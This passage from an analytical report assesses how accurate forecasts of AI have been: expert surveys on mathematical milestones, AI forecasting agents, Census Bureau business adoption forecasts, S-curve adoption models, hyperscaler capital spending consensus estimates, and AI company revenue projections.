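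AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that the survey's questions have stayed nearly identical since 2016, so answers from different rounds can be compared. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives two mathematical milestones from the 2023 round, and Todd gives one from 2024.

| Milestone | Survey | 50% date | Status in October 2026 |
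|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2023 | 2045 | Possibly met |
| A long-standing unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | Claimed, unverified |
| The same | 2024 | About 2054 | Claimed, unverified |
| Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2024 | 2042 | Not met |
| Full automation of all occupations | 2024 | 2098 | Not met |

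The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Todd writes that an AI system seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians may need several years to confirm it. Todd also writes that AI systems had produced solutions to hundreds of other open problems by October. A single confirmed solution to a sufficiently old and prominent problem would meet the milestone, even if the Navier–Stokes proof is never confirmed. Cotra judged that AI had practically reached publishable mathematics, which supports the first row, but she was applying her own standard.

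Some nearer milestones have probably also been met. In 2023 the respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI could fine-tune a language model by 2028. RE-Bench includes a task to fine-tune GPT-2, an early language model, and by the end of 2025 the best average AI score across the benchmark had passed that of human experts.

The dates in the table are also inconsistent. A machine that does every task better than people must also be better at mathematics, yet the 2024 survey dated such a machine 12 years before the solution of an unsolved mathematical problem. The 2023 survey had the same inconsistency, with a date of 2047 for every task. AI Impacts gives different questions to different respondents, which could produce a small difference by chance, but a 12-year gap more likely means that people give a later date when they think about one specific, difficult task.

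If the Navier–Stokes result holds up, the median forecast of 2054 was about 28 years too late. That gap overstates how wrong the forecast was, because a median of 2054 leaves some probability for every earlier year. If the chance of a solution were the same each year, a 50% chance by 2054 would imply about a 4% chance within the first 21 months. The LEAP experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, which on the same assumption implies about 6% within roughly a year of the survey. Todd's own estimate was 7% by December 2027.

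A single event that forecasters gave a 4% to 7% chance would be weak evidence against them, but results on the olympiad and FrontierMath also surprised the same kinds of forecasters in the same direction. All three cases come from mathematics, where answers are often easy to check, so they can't show that forecasts about law or medicine are equally far off.

### Experts on slow-moving questions

Outside AI, researchers have scored judgements over much longer periods. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and up to 25 years. The forecasts covered the number of countries with nuclear weapons and the borders between states, both of which rarely change. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons. On borders they did no better even at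 short range, and accuracy declined faster over time than it did on nuclear weapons.

Expertise can therefore be useful over decades in some subjects, and short-range results may indicate which ones. The short-range evidence on AI is mixed. In 2022, experts did better than superforecasters on the AI questions but still gave low probabilities to what happened.

The political questions were also easier to forecast than most AI questions in one respect. If a border has a 5% chance of moving in 25 years, a forecaster who knows only that such changes are rare will usually look accurate. The number of computer chips in the world or the score on a new benchmark is almost certain to change a lot, so a forecaster has to get the rate right. The AI questions that most resemble the political ones are about institutions, such as whether a country will pass a certain law.

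### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now enter these tournaments. A forecasting agent searches for information, looks up how often similar events have happened, and returns a probability. The newsletter Telling the Future (2026) describes three results from this year. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its forecasting benchmark. An agent from the company Preseen came third in the spring edition of the Metaculus Cup, a recurring tournament. In the summer edition, which was still running at the time, agents held five of the top ten places, including first.

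The newsletter's writer works with Preseen, but he is cautious about these results. A year earlier he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and he compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches. Parity on ForecastBench means the difference between agents and people was too small to be statistically significant. Such a result can come from too little data as well as from equal skill, as with Prieto's test of forecast horizon.

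He attributes the agents' success mainly to thoroughness. In half an hour an agent can do research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travel plans. But agents are sometimes overconfident, make mistakes with probabilities and miss connections that other forecasters would notice.

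The two examples are typical of what an agent can do well, because the answer depends on information that somebody has already published, and such information matters most at short range. A seasonal tournament also needs questions that resolve within a few months, so good results in one give little evidence about forecasts for 2035. For AI progress, fast research would help with errors caused by out-of-date information, such as a forecast for December that a model had already passed in April. It can't establish whether the task horizon will still be doubling every four months in 2030.

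Testing agents' longer-range forecasts is harder than testing people's. Researchers can't test a model trained on data up to 2026 by having it forecast 2025, because its training data may include the outcome. They can use an older model and block its access to recent web pages, but that only measures how good the older model was. They can instead record a current agent's forecasts for 2030 and wait, but much better agents will probably have replaced it by then.

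## Adoption over six months and over decades

When a firm says whether it will be using AI in six months, it is forecasting its own behaviour, and it knows more about its budget and plans than any panel does. The US Census Bureau has collected such forecasts every two weeks since September 2023, and they are among the few adoption forecasts that anyone can check against outcomes. Asking firms about their plans for 2035 isn't useful, so forecasters who look that far ahead usually fit S-shaped curves to past use.

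### The Census Bureau's business survey

The Census Bureau draws a new sample of 1.2 million American businesses each year for its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It divides them into groups of 200,000 and surveys each group every 12 weeks, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve (Allen, 2026). About 20,000 businesses answered each of the last four surveys of 2025, roughly a tenth of those asked.

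The survey asks whether the business used AI in the last two weeks and whether it expects to use AI during the next six months. Analysts treat the share expecting to use AI as the forecast and compare it with the share that reports using it six months later.

The two questions don't match exactly. A firm that uses AI for one project in March and then stops would be right to say in January that it will be using AI during the next six months, but would answer no in July. So even if every firm forecasts perfectly, expected use will be somewhat higher than the use the survey later measures.

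Yes-or-no answers can also make expected use too low. Suppose 18% of firms use AI, and each of the others has a 5% chance of starting within six months. The nonusers will all sensibly answer no, so expected use stays at 18%, but actual use will rise to about 22%. An error in the national figure therefore doesn't prove that individual firms misjudged their own chances.

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". Some respondents thought this didn't apply to them because they didn't see their business as producing either. Others answered no but were using AI for hiring or accounting, according to the bureau's explanation, quoted in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. The bureau now asks about AI in any business function. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that measured use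 rose from about 10% to 17% when the wording changed.

Multiplying the old figures by 1.7 doesn't make them comparable with the new ones, because the increase varied by industry. Allen found that measured use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. The change also prevents a like-for-like check of about six months of forecasts, since the outcome for a firm that answered the old question in August 2025 was measured only with the new one.

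The St. Louis Fed economists could use European data to predict how many American firms would report using AI for any purpose. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. In October 2025, 10% of American firms used AI in production, so the European relationship implies that 45% used it for some purpose. When asked the new, broader question, 17% of American firms said they did. Part of the gap may arise because the European survey lists eight technologies, which may help firms recall uses they would miss when asked a general question. Converting one adoption measure into another produced a much larger error than any of the six-month forecasts below.

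### How well firms foresaw their own use

*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper by Highfill and Samuels for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares firms' expectations of AI use from 2023 onwards with measured use six months later. They found that adoption was slower than firms expected at first, then briefly faster, and more recently close to expectations. The bureau's summary, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, reports an average error within 2 percentage points.

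National use changed little over six months, so even a small forecast error matters. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two straight segments to the old series and found that use grew by 1.2 points a year until about August 2024 and by 4.4 points a year afterwards. A forecaster who assumed no change would therefore have been wrong by about 0.6 points per half-year in the first period and 2.2 in the second. An average error of nearly 2 points would be worse than that forecast in the first period and only slightly better in the second.

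Three of the forecasts can be compared with simple rules. For the third quarter of 2023, TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, and that it grew by 14%. According to Allen, around 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and about 9% were using it by the end of June. For January 2026, Poets&Quants for Undergrads, an education news site, reports that the share was expected to rise by 4.7 points and ended up 0.7 points below the forecast.

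Errors in the table are the outcome minus the forecast, in percentage points. The recent-growth forecast uses Poleg's slower trend for early 2025, when the faster trend had barely begun, and his faster trend for 2026.

| Forecast made | Use at the time | Firms expected | Outcome | Firms' error | No-change error | Recent-growth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | 3.7% | 4.6% | 4.2% | −0.4 | +0.5 | – |
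| Early 2025 | 7% | 9% | 9% | 0 | +2 | +1.4 |
| January 2026 | 18% | 22.7% | 22% | −0.7 | +4.0 | +1.8 |

In 2023 firms did about as well as a rule that assumed no change. They did much better in early 2025, which is the best evidence that their answers contain information a trend lacks. The 2026 row overstates how well they did against the recent-growth rule, because that rule takes its 4.4 points a year from the old, narrower question. If the new wording raises growth by the same factor of 1.7 as it raises the level, the rule predicts a rise of 3.7 points, and its error is only 0.3 points.

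Expected use may also give early warning of a change in trend. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, notes that expected use began to rise in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its old trend until the beginning of 2025 and then rose faster. If so, firms signalled the acceleration about six months ahead, which is the horizon the question asks about. But Poleg's best-fitting break in actual use is also in August 2024, which would mean that expected and actual use changed trend at the same time. He calls the break exploratory, and a method that looks for a break in noisy data can easily misdate it by a few months.

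Highfill and Samuels think firms may be learning to judge where AI is useful to them. The shrinking errors fit that explanation, but they could also be due to luck. By mid-2026 the survey had produced only four non-overlapping six-month forecasts under the old wording and one under the new. The Bureau of Economic Analysis says that confirming the improvement will take a longer series.

Accuracy varied greatly across industries. TechInformed reports that finance and professional services firms underestimated how much their AI use would grow between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, although the national forecast was close. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* puts AI use among finance firms at 33.9% in early May 2026 and their expected use at about 39%. In retail, the figures were about 14% and 17%.

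Sampling noise accounts for some of the variation. According to the Economic Innovation Group, industry figures have standard errors of about 1 to 3 points. If expected use and later use each have a standard error of 2 points, the standard error of their difference is 2.8, and the measured forecast error would average about 2.3 points even if every firm had forecast perfectly. Averaging over a quarter would reduce this to about 1 point because each two-week survey goes to different firms.

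City figures seem noisier still. Poets&Quants reports that between January and July 2026 AI use rose by 14.9 percentage points in Tampa and fell by 8.6 in Phoenix, which had led the large metropolitan areas in January. It is hard to believe that more than a quarter of the AI-using firms in Phoenix stopped using it in six months while use was rising nationally.

### S-curves and their ceilings

The simplest S-shaped curve for adoption is the logistic curve,

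*A*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *A*(*t*) is the share of firms using AI at time *t*, *M* is the ceiling, *r* is the growth rate when use is still far below the ceiling, and *t*₀ is the date when use reaches half the ceiling.

Frank Bass proposed a related model in 1969 for sales of new consumer products. Let *f* be the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted, so that *A* = *Mf*. Then

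d*f*/d*t* = (*p* + *qf*)(1 − *f*).

The first factor is the rate at which the remaining firms adopt, and the last is the fraction of firms still to adopt. The rate is the sum of *p*, the rate at which firms adopt regardless of what others do (because of advertising, for example), and *qf*, which grows as more firms adopt and others imitate them. With no independent adopters (*p* = 0), the Bass model becomes a logistic curve with *r* = *q*.

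The ceiling matters most in the long run, but it has little effect on the early data. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate at any moment is

*r*(1 − *A*/*M*).

A rise in use from 3.7% to 10% lowers this growth rate by only about 7% if *M* is 100% and by about 14% if *M* is 50%. To tell these two values of *M* apart, a forecaster has to measure a slight slowdown in a series whose growth also depends on new models, prices and the economy.

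The Census figures make a good example. Use was 3.7% in September 2023 and about 10% some 26 months later, just before the wording changed. All four of these curves pass exactly through both points:

| Curve | Six months later | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 12.4% | 56% |
| Logistic, ceiling 50% | 12.3% | 39% |
| Logistic, ceiling 20% | 11.7% | 19% |
| Bass, ceiling 100%, *p* = 0.01 | 12.0% | 42% |

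The six-month forecasts are within 0.7 points of each other, while the five-year forecasts differ by a factor of three. Even a forecaster who knew the ceiling would still be uncertain, because a small amount of independent adoption lowers the five-year forecast from 56% to 42% (last row). If some firms would have adopted without imitating others, imitation explains less of the past growth, so the estimate of imitation is lower.

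The adoption curves with ceilings of 50% and 100% differ by half a percentage point after one year, two points after two years and five after three. A forecaster would need about three more years of consistently worded data to see a clear difference.

The readings in between don't help determine the ceiling either. Allen's growth figures imply that use was about 5.7% in September 2024, and all four curves give 5.9% to 6.2% for that month. Even exponential growth with no ceiling would give slightly more than 5.7%. Growth had sped up since 2023, so a best-fit estimate of the ceiling would be as high as the software allowed and wouldn't indicate where adoption will stop.

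Forecasters can use the data to estimate the lowest plausible ceiling. On a logistic curve, the percentage points gained per year peak when use reaches half the ceiling. If yearly gains are still rising when use is at 10%, the ceiling is probably above 20%. Allen reports that growth slowed in the second quarter of 2025, except in finance, and a forecaster might have taken that slowdown for the peak.

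The first outcome under the new wording also counts slightly against a low ceiling. If ceilings rose in proportion when the wording changed, the old 20% ceiling becomes 34%. Starting from 18% in January 2026, the curve with that ceiling gives 20.8% for July, and the curve with a 100% ceiling gives 21.9%. The outcome was about 22%. This evidence is weak because the two forecasts differ by only about one percentage point and nobody knows how the wording affects the ceiling.

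Both models also assume that the ceiling is constant and that adopters never stop using the product. The first assumption suits a product like a refrigerator, which does the same job for decades. AI capabilities change every few months, so a firm with no use for AI in 2023 may have several uses for it in 2028. A forecast of the long-run ceiling therefore depends partly on a forecast of capability, and any errors in the capability forecast carry over.

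### Competing measures of adoption

At the end of 2025, estimates of American AI adoption ranged from 18% to 78%, largely because they measured different things. The Census figure of 18% is a share of firms. Allen compares it with two other surveys. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI (which produces text, images or code) for work. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty estimated, based on executives' answers, that 78% of the workforce worked at firms that used some form of AI, and 54% at firms that used language models.

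Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56.2% of workers. In the Census survey, 37% of these large firms report using AI. If the other 63% adopted it, the share of firms using AI would rise by 0.6 points, while the share of workers at firms using AI would rise by 35 points. An adoption shock among large companies could therefore barely change the headline Census figure, which is the share of firms using AI.

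Judging by the Census data, the mix of firm sizes explains less than half of the gap between the Census and executive surveys, though Allen thinks it explains much of it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney and colleagues (2026) found that weighting the Census answers by employment raises measured use from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from who answers and how they understand the question. Allen suggests that Census respondents may think the question refers only to substantial use, and that senior executives may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

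Payment records measure AI adoption without relying on survey answers. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, publishes an index of the share of its business customers that pay for AI services. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) puts that share at 50.4% in March 2026, alongside a government estimate of 18.9%. Ramp argues that transactions are more reliable than surveys. Its transaction data show what firms buy, but cover only Ramp's own customers. According to Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026), 80% of its customers with venture-capital funding pay for AI.

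A change in the customer mix can therefore move such an index even if no firm changes its behaviour. Suppose 15% of customers are venture-backed, and 80% of them pay for AI, compared with 45% of the others. The index is then about 50%. If the venture-backed share rises to 25%, the index rises to about 54%, unless the company corrects for the change in mix. Payment data also miss free use. Ramp acknowledges that it probably undercounts businesses that get Google's Gemini free with their office software.

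The measures agree much better on growth than on level. The last column of the next table gives the gain in logits.

| Measure | Rise over one year | Growth | Gain (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in the Census survey, old wording, to September 2025 | 5.7% to 9.6% | 68% | 0.56 |
| Workers in the Real-Time Population Survey, to November 2025 | 31.0% to 40.7% | 31% | 0.42 |
| Ramp's customers, to March 2026 | 35% to 50.4% | 44% | 0.63 |

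In percentage terms, adoption seems to be growing twice as fast among firms as among workers. Most of that difference disappears on the logit scale, because a measure that starts at 6% has much more room to grow than one that starts at 31%. The periods differ by a few months, so the remaining differences may not mean much. A forecaster can use one of these measures to check the growth of another, but not its level.

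AI companies' usage records would show how heavily customers use AI as well as how many use it. Allen points out that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the investment in AI. Total usage could then rise steeply while the share of firms using AI hardly changed. Revenue is easier for outsiders to observe and could rise in the same way, but it also depends on prices.

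### Two adoption forecasts with outcomes

Nobody seems to have scored an S-curve forecast of AI use yet, but two groups have forecast particular adoption measures for dates that have now passed.

On 19 December 2025, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open asked forecasters to predict the AI adoption rate among American businesses in April 2026, as measured by Ramp's index (*What will be the overall artificial intelligence (AI) model adoption rate*, 2025). Growth had stalled in the second half of 2025, according to the question. Within a day, the crowd's median forecast was about 44%, with a 39% probability on the range from 40% to 45% and 9% on the range from 50% to 55%. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported an April rate of 50.6%, around the 91st percentile of the crowd's distribution.

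Ramp's figures imply that the index stood at 45.0% in November, so the crowd's median was below the latest value of a series that had been rising for most of the year. The index rose by 1.6 points in December alone. Assuming no change from November would have given an error of 5.6 points, compared with about 7 for the crowd. Extending the average growth from April to November 2025 would have given 48.5%, an error of 2.1 points. One early forecast from a crowd that may have been small isn't much evidence, but it shows that forecasters can mistake a few slow months for a ceiling.

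The LEAP panel forecast the intensity of use, measured as the percentage of US work hours assisted by generative AI, as estimated by later rounds of a St. Louis Fed study or a similar source. The experts' median forecasts were 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, as quoted in *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a play-money prediction market on the same question.

Todd gives the outcome for 2025 as 5.7%. The experts forecast a rise from 4% to 8% over two years, which would not reach 5.7% until about the end of 2026, so their forecast was roughly a year late. The estimate for November 2024 was already about 4.1%, so their forecast for 2025 amounted to no growth. They made it during 2025, so out-of-date information may have misled them, as it did on the task horizon.

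The rise from 4.1% to 5.7% is a gain of about 0.35 logits in a year. At that pace the share would reach 18% in the autumn of 2029 and 25% by the end of 2030. The experts' forecast for 2030 is moderately below this projection, but two estimates are too few to establish a trend. The prediction market's median for 2030 is between 20% and 25%, with a 20% chance that the share will exceed half of all work hours, but very few people have traded on it.

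### Use, intensity and economic effect

A firm can start using AI in an afternoon by buying a subscription, but the effect on its output may take years to show. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) places adoption before measurable effects on productivity and employment, as do Sarma and colleagues. Intensity of use belongs between the two, and it can keep growing after the share of firms using AI has reached its ceiling. A levelling S-curve for that share therefore doesn't mean that the effect on the economy has levelled off.

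Most workers who use AI don't use it every day. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers had used generative AI for work by November 2025, 35% had used it in the previous week, and 12% had used it on every day of that week. All three figures grew by about a third in a year. Daily users made up 29% of all users in both years, so by this measure use grew because more people used AI, not because the average user used it more often. Executives in the Atlanta Fed's survey also report light use, with 35% using AI for up to an hour a week and 29% for one to five hours.

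A rough calculation shows why the economic effect is still hard to see. The share of all working time that AI saves is

share of workers using AI × share of their hours with AI help × time saved per hour of help.

AI assists 5.7% of all work hours, and 41% of workers use it, so users get help for about 14% of their hours. If AI saves a quarter of each assisted hour, it saves 1.4% of all working time (0.25 × 5.7%). That time adds to output only if workers put it to use. The saving also accumulated over about three years, during which productivity changed for many other reasons.

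*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of senior executives, found that over 80% of firms reported no impact from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

How researchers measure adoption can also determine whether they find an effect. In *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, Makridis, Highfill and Samuels found that output since 2020 had grown faster in the combinations of state and industry where more workers reported using AI. The pattern disappeared when they instead used the Census survey's industry figures for firms, perhaps because the worker data are more detailed. Makridis and colleagues describe the result only as a correlation. Some of the growth came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the correlation may arise partly because growing industries adopt AI sooner.

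The second half of Highfill and Samuels's study followed early adopters for longer. In 2019 the Census Bureau asked firms why they had used AI between 2016 and 2018. The most common reasons were to improve the quality or reliability of a process, upgrade outdated processes, automate workers' tasks, and expand the range of goods or services. Highfill and Samuels then examined how output, inputs and productivity changed in the industries where each reason was common.

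Productivity later grew relatively faster in industries that wanted to expand their range of goods or services, according to TechInformed. Industries that wanted to automate labour had no statistically significant fall in labour's contribution to output growth, although they used more capital and bought fewer services from other firms. AI use was also associated with more intensive spending on research and development, which Highfill and Samuels say may be a sign of changes that firms are still planning. They call the overall link between motives and outcomes murky, partly because industry data are too coarse to isolate the firms that adopted AI.

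These results are a poor guide to the timing of effects from today's AI. The firms surveyed in 2019 were mostly using older machine-learning software, which required more specialised staff than a chatbot subscription does. A fair number may also have got what they wanted from the software without any effect showing in industry-wide figures.

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues nevertheless expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%, over the next three years. Employees, asked separately, expect AI to raise employment by 0.5%. The three years end around the end of 2028, but these forecasts will be harder to score than the Census ones because a 0.7% change is small compared with employment's usual fluctuations over three years. Someone will first have to estimate how many people firms would have employed without AI.

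## Forecasts of AI revenue and investment

Forecasts of revenue and investment are easier to score than forecasts of employment, because listed companies report their revenue and investment every quarter. Financial analysts also revise their forecasts all year, so researchers can check whether the errors shrink as the reporting date approaches.

### How analysts reach a consensus

The most closely watched investment forecasts are for capital spending (capex) by the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta that run enormous data centres. Capex pays for buildings, chips and other long-lasting equipment. Analysts at banks and research firms model each company separately, and data providers such as FactSet average the estimates into a consensus.

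Analysts rely heavily on guidance, a company's own published forecast, which managers usually update when they report results. On 26 January 2026, the consensus for Meta's 2026 capex was nearly $110 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). Shortly afterwards, Meta issued guidance of $115 billion to $135 billion. By late April, S&P Global put the consensus at nearly $125 billion, the midpoint of that range. Analysts had in effect adopted Meta's forecast, which was also too low, since Meta later raised it to between $135 billion and $145 billion.

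Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that consensus estimates at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied capital spending growth of about 20%, but actual growth exceeded 50% both times. The next table compares the consensus with a rule that repeats the previous year's growth rate, using yearly totals from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The comparison assumes that Goldman Sachs and Vanguard count roughly the same companies.

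| Year | Consensus | Previous growth repeated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $185 billion | $149 billion | $241 billion |
| 2025 | $289 billion | $377 billion | $416 billion |
| 2026 | $527 billion (in December 2025) | $718 billion | $777–794 billion (later consensus) |

Analysts beat the rule in 2024 because spending had dipped in 2023 and they expected it to recover. Since then the rule has been far more accurate.

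The later errors came from expecting growth to slow. In December 2025, analysts thought yearly growth in capex would fall from 75% to 25% by the end of 2026. Fitzgerald (2026) found in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Edwards (2026) reported in *AI may generate only half the profit needed to justify the investment* that Goldman Sachs' strategists expected 2026 spending to exceed the consensus, though they also thought growth would begin to slow. By comparing AI with earlier investment booms, Goldman Sachs had suggested that the total could reach $727 billion, $200 billion above the consensus, but even that now looks too low.

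### The forecasts for 2026

Most of the correction came when companies announced their plans. The consensus figures below are for Goldman Sachs' group of hyperscalers, and the companies' plans are for Fitzgerald's group of four.

| Date | Consensus for 2026 | Plans of the four companies |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, before third-quarter results | $465 billion | – |
| 18 December 2025 | $527 billion | – |
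| January 2026, before fourth-quarter results | $540 billion | – |
| After fourth-quarter results | $667 billion | Over $640 billion |
| Spring 2026 | $755 billion | – |
| July and August 2026 | $794 billion | $720–745 billion |
| October 2026 | – | $720–740 billion |

The January figure, $540 billion, is calculated from Finviz's *AI Overdrive*, which reports that the next figure, $667 billion, was $127 billion higher. The spring consensus of $755 billion comes from Kharkov (2026), *Analysts see U.S. hyperscalers spending $755 billion on capex in 2026*, and the August consensus comes from Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). The growth rates published with the $667 billion and $755 billion figures both imply a 2025 total of about $412 billion, so the two figures probably cover the same group of companies.

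The two columns aren't directly comparable, because Goldman Sachs' group probably also includes Oracle. In the companies' October total, Microsoft's $170 billion appears to be for its financial year ending in June 2027, while the other three plans are for calendar 2026. Even so, the four had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, and would reach about $725 billion if they spent as much in the fourth quarter as in the third.

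Amazon, Alphabet and Meta raised the midpoints of their planned spending ranges by 10% to 12% between the start of the year and October. They underestimated their own spending, but by much less than the analysts did. If August's consensus is right, the December forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5, equivalent to about seven and a half months of growth at that year's pace.

Forecasts can seem to disagree when they cover different groups of companies. In February, *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2026) estimated capital expenditure of about $750 billion for the five largest hyperscalers, $83 billion more than the consensus at the time. But its forecast growth rate was 67%, compared with the 62% implied by the consensus, so most of the gap came from what each estimate counted.

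Hyperscaler capex is also a rough measure of AI investment. In August, Goldman Sachs estimated that a hyperscaler capex figure of $794 billion understated worldwide AI investment by about $200 billion, because it left out private and foreign companies. Goldman also estimated that the figure overstated AI investment within the United States by a similar amount, because some of the money is spent abroad or on things other than AI.

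### Annualised revenue and booked revenue

The best-known revenue forecasts for AI companies concern annualised revenue, also called the run rate, which scales up recent sales to a full year. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, takes Anthropic's formula from the prospectus for its stock-market listing:

run rate = 13 × usage fees over the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees.

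Booked revenue is what a company actually earned over a period. If revenue grows steadily by a factor *G* over a year and ends at a run rate of *R*, the revenue booked in that year is

*R* × (1 − 1/*G*) / ln *G*.

If a company's run rate grows tenfold over a year at a steady rate, its booked revenue for that year is 39% of the final run rate. Anthropic's run rate grew about tenfold in 2025, to roughly $9 billion, and it booked $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Its booked revenue was higher than 39%, at 51% of the final run rate, because growth was faster in the first half of the year. A forecast of $9 billion in revenue for 2025 would have been about right for the run rate but nearly double the booked revenue.

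Anthropic includes the full value of sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news report. Adding the two companies' revenues therefore combines figures measured in different ways.

### The forecast that was too low by half

At the end of 2024, respondents to AI Digest's survey forecast what the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be a year later. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Of the 111 usable 80% ranges, only 57.7% contained the outcome, the lowest share for any question in the survey that asked for a range.

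The survey gave $4.7 billion as the starting value, but OpenAI's part of that came from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the actual total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The error can be split into an out-of-date baseline and an underestimate of growth:

30.4/16 = (6.4/4.7) × (4.75/3.4), or 1.9 = 1.36 × 1.40.

Here 4.75 is the actual growth factor in 2025, and 3.4 is the growth factor from $4.7 billion to the median forecast. On this reading, the two causes contributed about equally.

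That assumes respondents took $4.7 billion to be a year-end figure. Respondents who noticed the August date would have spread the 3.4-fold increase over 16 months, which is 2.5-fold a year. Many of the written explanations do mention growth of two- to threefold a year. At 2.5-fold a year, revenue would have reached $6.4 billion in December 2024, which was the actual figure, and $16 billion a year later. On this reading, the old baseline caused none of the error, which came entirely from underestimating growth in 2025. Different respondents will have read the question differently, so the truth is probably between the two readings.

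Revenue was 1.9 times the forecast, but it reached the forecast level only about five months early. Revenue that grows 4.75-fold a year doubles every 5.3 months, and a factor of 1.9 is 0.93 doublings. If revenue had grown 2.5-fold a year, the same ratio would have put it more than eight months early.

### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

The first three forecasts in this table are for annualised revenue and the last is for booked revenue.

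| Forecast | Date | Forecast value | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, for OpenAI and Anthropic | End of 2026 | $90 billion | About $131 billion |
| AI 2027, for the leading company | September 2026 | $38 billion | About $71 billion (Anthropic) |
| Todd, for frontier AI companies | End of 2026 | $225 billion | About $131 billion, plus smaller companies |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's own projections, combined | 2027 | $85 billion | $108 billion (third quarter of 2026 × 4) |

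The $131 billion consists of $81 billion for Anthropic on 31 October, from its prospectus, and $50 billion for OpenAI at the end of November. The OpenAI figure comes from unnamed people quoted in *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. OpenAI's chief financial officer has said publicly that the figure was close to $50 billion at the end of September.

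The $108 billion also depends partly on an unnamed source, who told Bloomberg that OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Anthropic reported $17 billion for the same quarter in its filing. The Information had called the companies' projections for 2027 optimistic.

AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, but it greatly underestimated revenue. Even OpenAI, which now has less revenue than Anthropic, was well above $38 billion in September. Todd notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had passed the superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion by July. His own forecast is probably too high, since revenue would have to rise by about 70% in the last weeks of the year to reach it.

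Trend extrapolation did better than the companies' plans. Early in 2026 Epoch AI fitted exponential curves to both companies' annualised revenue. gu-log's *Epoch Data* (2026), a summary of the analysis, gives growth of 10-fold a year for Anthropic and 3.4-fold for OpenAI. The companies reportedly planned for growth of at most 4-fold and about 2.2-fold. Ten months of growth at each rate gives these values for the end of October:

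| Company | End of 2025 | Trend | Company plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $9 billion | $61 billion | $29 billion | $81 billion |
| OpenAI | $20 billion | $55 billion | $39 billion | About $50 billion |

The trends were too low for Anthropic and slightly too high for OpenAI, so their sum was only about a tenth below the actual total. The plans added up to roughly half the actual total, but they may have been for booked revenue, which would make the comparison less exact. Epoch had also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to 7-fold a year since July 2025. A forecaster who used that slower rate would have expected about $46 billion.

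The trends also implied that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI around August 2026, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027. Anthropic was ahead by May at the latest. Its run rate was above $47 billion that month, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, while OpenAI's booked revenue for the second quarter was equivalent to about $27 billion a year.

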